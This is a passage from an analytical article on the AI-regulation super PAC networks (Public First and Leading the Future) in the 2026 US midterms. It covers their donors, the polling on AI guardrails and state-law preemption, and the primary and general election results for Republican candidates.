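Fiefia talks about states' rights more than anyone else in this dispute. He told KSL that Trump's order disregarded the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution doesn't give to the federal government. In April he told voters that defending states' rights was especially important when a fellow Republican was president, because it would show that the principle was real.

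Yet he also told KSL that he supports "a singular national framework", provided Congress writes it. On the December panel he said the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while the states keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Half of HB 286 would fall to Congress under that division. He plans to bring the bill back anyway, arguing that states have had to step in because Congress hasn't acted.

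Fiefia's position is therefore also partly conditional, but he would permanently leave some subjects to the states, while Stewart has not named any that he would.

### Candidates whom both sides like

The rival networks disagree less than their advertisements suggest. Josh Vlasto, a leader of Leading the Future, told CNBC that his group does not oppose state laws as such and pointed to its support for New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers. The group came to support the act only after the governor got lawmakers to weaken the law's reporting duties and penalties. It still spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who had championed the tougher version.

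Byron Donalds, a Florida congressman running for governor, has had help from both networks. Axios reported in February 2026 that Leading the Future had put $5 million towards his campaign. The group wants to end the patchwork of state rules, and Florida's governor at the time, Ron DeSantis, was a prominent Republican advocate of state AI laws. A successor who was less keen on them would help the group a lot.

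In July, Public First Action named Donalds and Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody among the conservatives it was promoting as supporters of AI regulation. The advertisements were part of a $15 million project for Republican candidates, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). For the next round, the group gave two more specific reasons to praise a Republican: support for tighter chip controls and opposition to preemption in the defence bill. It didn't say whether either applied to Donalds.

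If Public First Action liked Donalds's record on chips, there is no real conflict between the two networks. Leading the Future also says it wants to keep China behind, and a congressman can vote for export controls and later leave AI companies alone as governor. If Public First Action meant that Donalds would defend state AI laws, one of the networks has misjudged him.

### Who pays for the campaign

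Anthropic's $20 million gives Stewart's opponents an easy line of attack. When Stewart's super PAC supported Celeste Maloy, her primary opponent Phil Lyman cited it as proof that she was helping Anthropic shape the rules for its own industry. "You don't need to coordinate with someone to know they're buying your steak dinner," he told Deseret News. Stewart replied that his group interviewed Maloy like any other candidate, which answers a charge of favouritism towards a former employee but not Lyman's objection to the donors.

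Public First Action has a better answer to him. Its spokesman told CNBC that Anthropic restricted the $20 million to educating the public about AI policy and that the group can't use it for political purposes. If so, other donors paid for the campaign advertisements, and the group doesn't name them. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculated that at least $5.5 million from donors other than Anthropic had passed through the nonprofit to its super PACs. The sum has grown since, and in the second quarter of 2026 the nonprofit sent nearly $10 million to the Democratic super PAC alone.

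Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its top AI issue, yet it declined to discuss its donors with Transformer. Carson later told CNBC that the donors include employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X, but did not name them. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who has publicly identified himself as a donor, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard".

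Leading the Future discloses the donors to its super PACs, though its issue-advertising arm, Build American AI, doesn't disclose its own. The industry's side has the better record on donor disclosure.

Molly White, a critic of the technology industry who runs Citation Needed, questions Anthropic's motives. She told Michigan Public that the fight between the two networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Her tracker page on the network, *Public First*, notes that critics think Anthropic is pushing policies that would help its business. They have a point, because a law requiring safety plans costs least for a company that already publishes them, as Anthropic does.

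Anthropic said it made the gift because it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while "vast resources" flowed to opponents of regulation. Both accounts can be true, because a company may sincerely want a rule that also suits it.

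## Do Republican voters agree, and does it change how they vote?

In June 2026 Stewart told Deseret News that regulating AI is "an 80/20 issue". The newspaper reported that his group relies on surveys in which 80 percent of voters said the government should put guardrails on AI development even if that slowed it down. It didn't name the surveys, but one may be a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that works on AI and national security.

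The 80 percent covers voters of every party, but if the surveys were sound, most Republicans agree with Stewart in general terms. Trump won about half the vote in 2024. Suppose the surveys had the same mix of voters, and everyone who didn't want guardrails had voted for Trump. Then 30 of every 50 Trump voters, or 60 percent, would still have wanted them.

The surveys' general terms make the results hard to interpret. The questions did mention slower development as a drawback, so people had a reason to say no. But the objection Republicans hear most often is that rules would let China win, and a question that mentioned China might have drawn a different answer. "Guardrails" is also vague. A father who wants chatbots kept away from his children and an engineer who wants the government to test frontier models would both count towards the 80 percent, though neither may care about the other's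 rule. And "80/20" implies that the other 20 percent are all opponents, when some of them may be unsure.

### What Republicans think about preemption

Polls on preemption are a harder test, because Republican voters who agree with Stewart's network on it have to disagree with their own leaders. In November 2025, Trump and House leaders were trying to put preemption in the annual defence bill. That month the Institute for Family Studies, a research group that opposes preemption, commissioned a YouGov poll asking voters whether they would support or oppose Congress using a military spending bill to stop states from regulating AI.

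In the Institute for Family Studies' *Poll*, 57 percent of respondents opposed preemption and 19 percent favoured it. Trump voters were less sure, with 43 percent opposed, 25 percent in favour and 32 percent who didn't know. The institute advertised majorities against preemption "across parties", but fewer than half of Trump voters opposed it.

Even so, this is fairly good evidence for Stewart's side, because Trump himself wanted preemption and only a quarter of his voters agreed. The large undecided group is a reason for caution, since a popular president could win those voters over most easily.

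The question also has two flaws. It mentions the military spending bill, so some people may have objected to adding an unrelated law to that bill rather than to preemption itself. It also doesn't mention the national standard that industry-aligned Republicans say they eventually want in place of the state laws.

The institute had already found 3-to-1 opposition to the moratorium on state AI laws in June 2025. The same margin on an earlier proposal suggests that the defence bill wasn't the main reason people objected. But an opponent of preemption commissioned both polls, and a neutral sponsor might have found less opposition.

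Another of the institute's polls shows how much wording can matter. In September 2025, two months before the defence bill survey, it asked whether Congress should put first laws to make AI chatbots safer for children or laws to advance and subsidise the AI industry, such as preemption. Voters chose child safety by 9 to 1. The November result was three times friendlier to preemption, but voters' views probably hadn't changed that much in two months. The September question set children's safety against subsidies for an industry, and few people will pick the subsidies. An industry group could get a favourable answer just as easily by asking whether one clear national rulebook is better than fifty conflicting ones.

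A newer poll addresses Stewart's demand for testing more directly. *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* (Baeza Garcia, July 2026) reports strong bipartisan support for a federal agency to regulate AI and for a government-designed test to hold developers accountable. Such a test would go beyond the voluntary scheme Stewart praised the following month.

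### Agreement is cheap

People can favour a rule without it affecting how they vote. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) collects figures from the last weeks of the midterm campaign. When the *New York Times* and Siena asked voters to name, in their own words, the issue that mattered most to their vote, fewer than 0.5 percent named AI or data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI. The economy came first with 22 percent. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3 percent picked AI as the country's most important problem, more than picked education.

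In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage (2026) in *The AI factions*. That is compatible with few voters ranking AI first, because a voter can call any number of issues a major factor. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that more people named government corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war as factors than named AI. All these figures are for the whole electorate, not just Republicans. They suggest that AI mattered to many voters but was the top issue for very few.

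Brad Carson, Stewart's co-founder, answers that politics is "about stitching together intense voters, even if they're a small fraction of the ...". Hashim and colleagues compare AI to gun safety and abortion, which have rarely been top issues for most voters but have enough single-issue supporters to swing an election. This theory is reasonable and would work best in a primary, where few people vote. But it requires that some Republicans feel this strongly about AI and that somebody tells them which candidate is on their side.

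Data centres are the only part of the subject on which there is clear evidence that voters feel strongly. By Gage's count, voters opposed them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states on November 3, 2026. Gage thinks populists on the left and Trump's supporters on the right were voting together. This opposition doesn't help Stewart much. His super PAC, Defending Our Values, is neutral on data centres, according to Deseret News, and someone angry about a data centre's use of water or electricity has no particular reason to want safety tests on the models it runs.

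### The July campaign for Republicans

In July 2026 the network announced a $15 million project for Republicans, its largest appeal to the right. More than $7 million was for advertisements, which began immediately with Hawley, Cotton, Moody and Donalds. Axios reported that the group planned over the following month to praise a dozen Republicans who supported tighter chip controls.

Hawley won a six-year term in 2024, so an advertisement praising him can't have been meant to win him a seat in 2026. It makes more sense as a reward, and as a signal to other Republicans that somebody will spend money on them if they take the same line. On that reading, the project targeted politicians at least as much as voters.

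Most of the money must have come from the nonprofit or its donors, because Stewart's own super PAC had less than $315,000 left at the end of June. Some of it was for polling conservatives' attitudes to AI. Those polls warrant the same caution as the institute's, since the sponsor has an obvious interest in the results.

### What the voters of Utah saw

By then, Defending Our Values had already campaigned in Stewart's home state, spending nearly $880,000 in early June on advertisements for Representative Celeste Maloy, his former chief counsel, in her primary against Phil Lyman. It had spent more on only one other candidate, Carlos De La Cruz in Texas ($1.5 million). Its spending on Maloy had passed $950,000 by the time Wieder described the campaign in the Los Angeles Times article *'I got crushed'*.

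The group said it was backing Maloy because she had "worked the issue" of AI regulation and shown leadership among Republicans. She had acted as a go-between for Utah's lawmakers and the White House after the administration stopped the state's bill on frontier models. But one of the advertisements gave voters a different reason: "President Trump said it best, 'Celeste Maloy will never let you down.'"

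The group was founded to promote AI safeguards, and its co-founder was disappointed by Trump's treatment of the Utah bill, but it asked Republicans to vote for its candidate, Maloy, because Trump liked her. This was sensible campaigning, and it suggests the group thought Trump's approval would win more Republican primary votes than support for AI guardrails would. If 80 percent of those voters cared about guardrails, the best use of the $950,000 would have been to tell them that Maloy supported guardrails.

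Wieder found that both networks had largely avoided mentioning AI and that many of their advertisements were generic enough to fit almost any candidate. The main exception, and a clear contrast with Utah, was a Democratic primary in Manhattan, where the Public First network told voters that Alex Bores "saw how dangerous unregulated AI could be" and had written a law to hold large technology companies to account. In February, the nonprofit had also run an advertisement about AI policy that praised a Republican, Senator Marsha Blackburn.

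Maloy won the primary on June 23. Her victory is poor evidence that safeguards are popular among Republicans, because she was a sitting member of Congress with the president's praise and nearly $1 million of outside help. In her debate with Lyman, she defended state regulation of AI while he warned against government intervention, but the advertisement didn't mention this disagreement. Both were worried about the huge, locally controversial data centre planned for Box Elder County and wanted more transparency. Lyman told Wieder he was not sceptical of AI and thought the future was "bright" with it.

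Lyman attacked Stewart himself, saying, "It makes you wonder if he's still really controlling that seat." Stewart's help might have hurt a candidate less able than Maloy to withstand that attack.

### A good record in the primaries

The Public First network's record in the rest of the primary season looks very strong on paper. In its first 11 races, counting both parties, it lost only Bores's, after spending about $15 million on him. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported that two of the network's Texas Republicans, De La Cruz and Alex Mealer, failed to win outright in March. Both later won their runoffs.

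But Leading the Future, the industry's network, had an equally good record. Of the 28 candidates it had backed by then, 25 had won their primaries, one had lost, and two had primaries still to come. The two networks want opposite things from Congress, so if nearly everyone they support wins, the most likely explanation is that both are good at picking candidates who were going to win anyway.

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how this works in the cryptocurrency industry, whose political spending the AI networks have copied. The industry's main super PAC boasted of winning about 92 percent of its races in 2026. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. A network can get a high win rate by spreading small sums over safe seats.

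Bores's defeat doesn't prove much either. Republicans had no say in the Manhattan race, and Democrats were choosing between two supporters of safeguards. Micah Lasher, who beat Bores, also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

### November 3

Republicans of every kind lost badly in the general election. The next morning, Franzen (2026) reported in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that Democrats had taken both houses of Congress and flipped at least seven Senate seats. One of those seats was in Kansas, where no Democrat had won a Senate race since 1932. Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that it was, by some measures, the Democrats' best result since Watergate.

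The table gives the main results for each network, as Gage listed them on November 6. It leaves out Leading the Future's wins in safe seats.

| Network | Party | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Republicans | Pete Ricketts (Nebraska, Senate) | Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida) |
| Public First | Democrats | Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania), Scott Wiener (California) | None |
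| Leading the Future | Republicans | None | Darline Graham (South Carolina, Senate), Aaron Flint (Montana), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina) |
| Leading the Future | Democrats | Jared Moskowitz (Florida) | None |

A candidate's party predicts almost every result in the table, whichever network backed the candidate. Republicans lost with either the industry's money or Stewart's. Stan reports that Public First called the night "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", and the industry did lose its biggest bets. But the same voters also rejected four of the five Republicans on Public First's side, which Stewart is responsible for.

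In one Florida district the networks backed opposing candidates. Public First supported Singer, the Republican, and Leading the Future supported Moskowitz, a sitting Democratic congressman, who won. The simpler explanation for Democratic victories is that it was a very good year for the party. Voter support for AI safeguards doesn't easily explain this one, since the Democrat had the industry's help.

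Ricketts is the one Republican in the table who won, but his race is no better as evidence. According to White, the cryptocurrency industry spent almost $13.5 million against his independent opponent, Dan Osborn, because Ricketts sits on the Senate Banking Committee. With that much money spent for a reason other than AI, nobody can say how much AI affected the result.

By late October, the AI networks had also mostly stayed out of the close races. They had put $50.7 million into the primaries, but only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Observers told Sledge that the groups had noticed how much the public had come to dislike AI.

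A fairer test of Stewart's idea would compare Republicans who campaigned on AI safeguards in their advertisements with Republicans in similar districts who didn't, and check whether the first group lost by less. Judged only by wins and losses, De La Cruz's defeat is no more evidence against AI safeguards than Graham's is against light regulation.

### Who owns the issue

The campaign made Big Tech a more common theme in political advertising, which matters for Stewart's pitch. Democrats and their allies ran only two advertisements mentioning Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. In 2026 the theme appeared in paid advertising in 136 races for Congress and governor, according to Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026). The number of races is striking, but Tech Oversight's claim that Democrats have found a winning message needs some discounting, because the group advocates for Democrats to keep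 using that message.

Most of these advertisements tied Republicans to technology billionaires, tax breaks or data centres. One attacked Ricketts for supporting tax giveaways to Meta and Mark Zuckerberg. Stewart's network had supported Ricketts for his stand on AI, but Public First's backing doesn't seem to have protected him from the charge that he was a friend of Big Tech.

Some Republicans have tried to use the issue. Hashim and colleagues report that a Trump-backed super PAC attacked Democrats over their links to data centres, and that James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, featured his lawsuit against OpenAI in his advertisements. Uthmeier's approach is closer to what Stewart needs than anything Defending Our Values told Utah voters, because it gives Republicans a reason to connect their party with holding an AI company to account.
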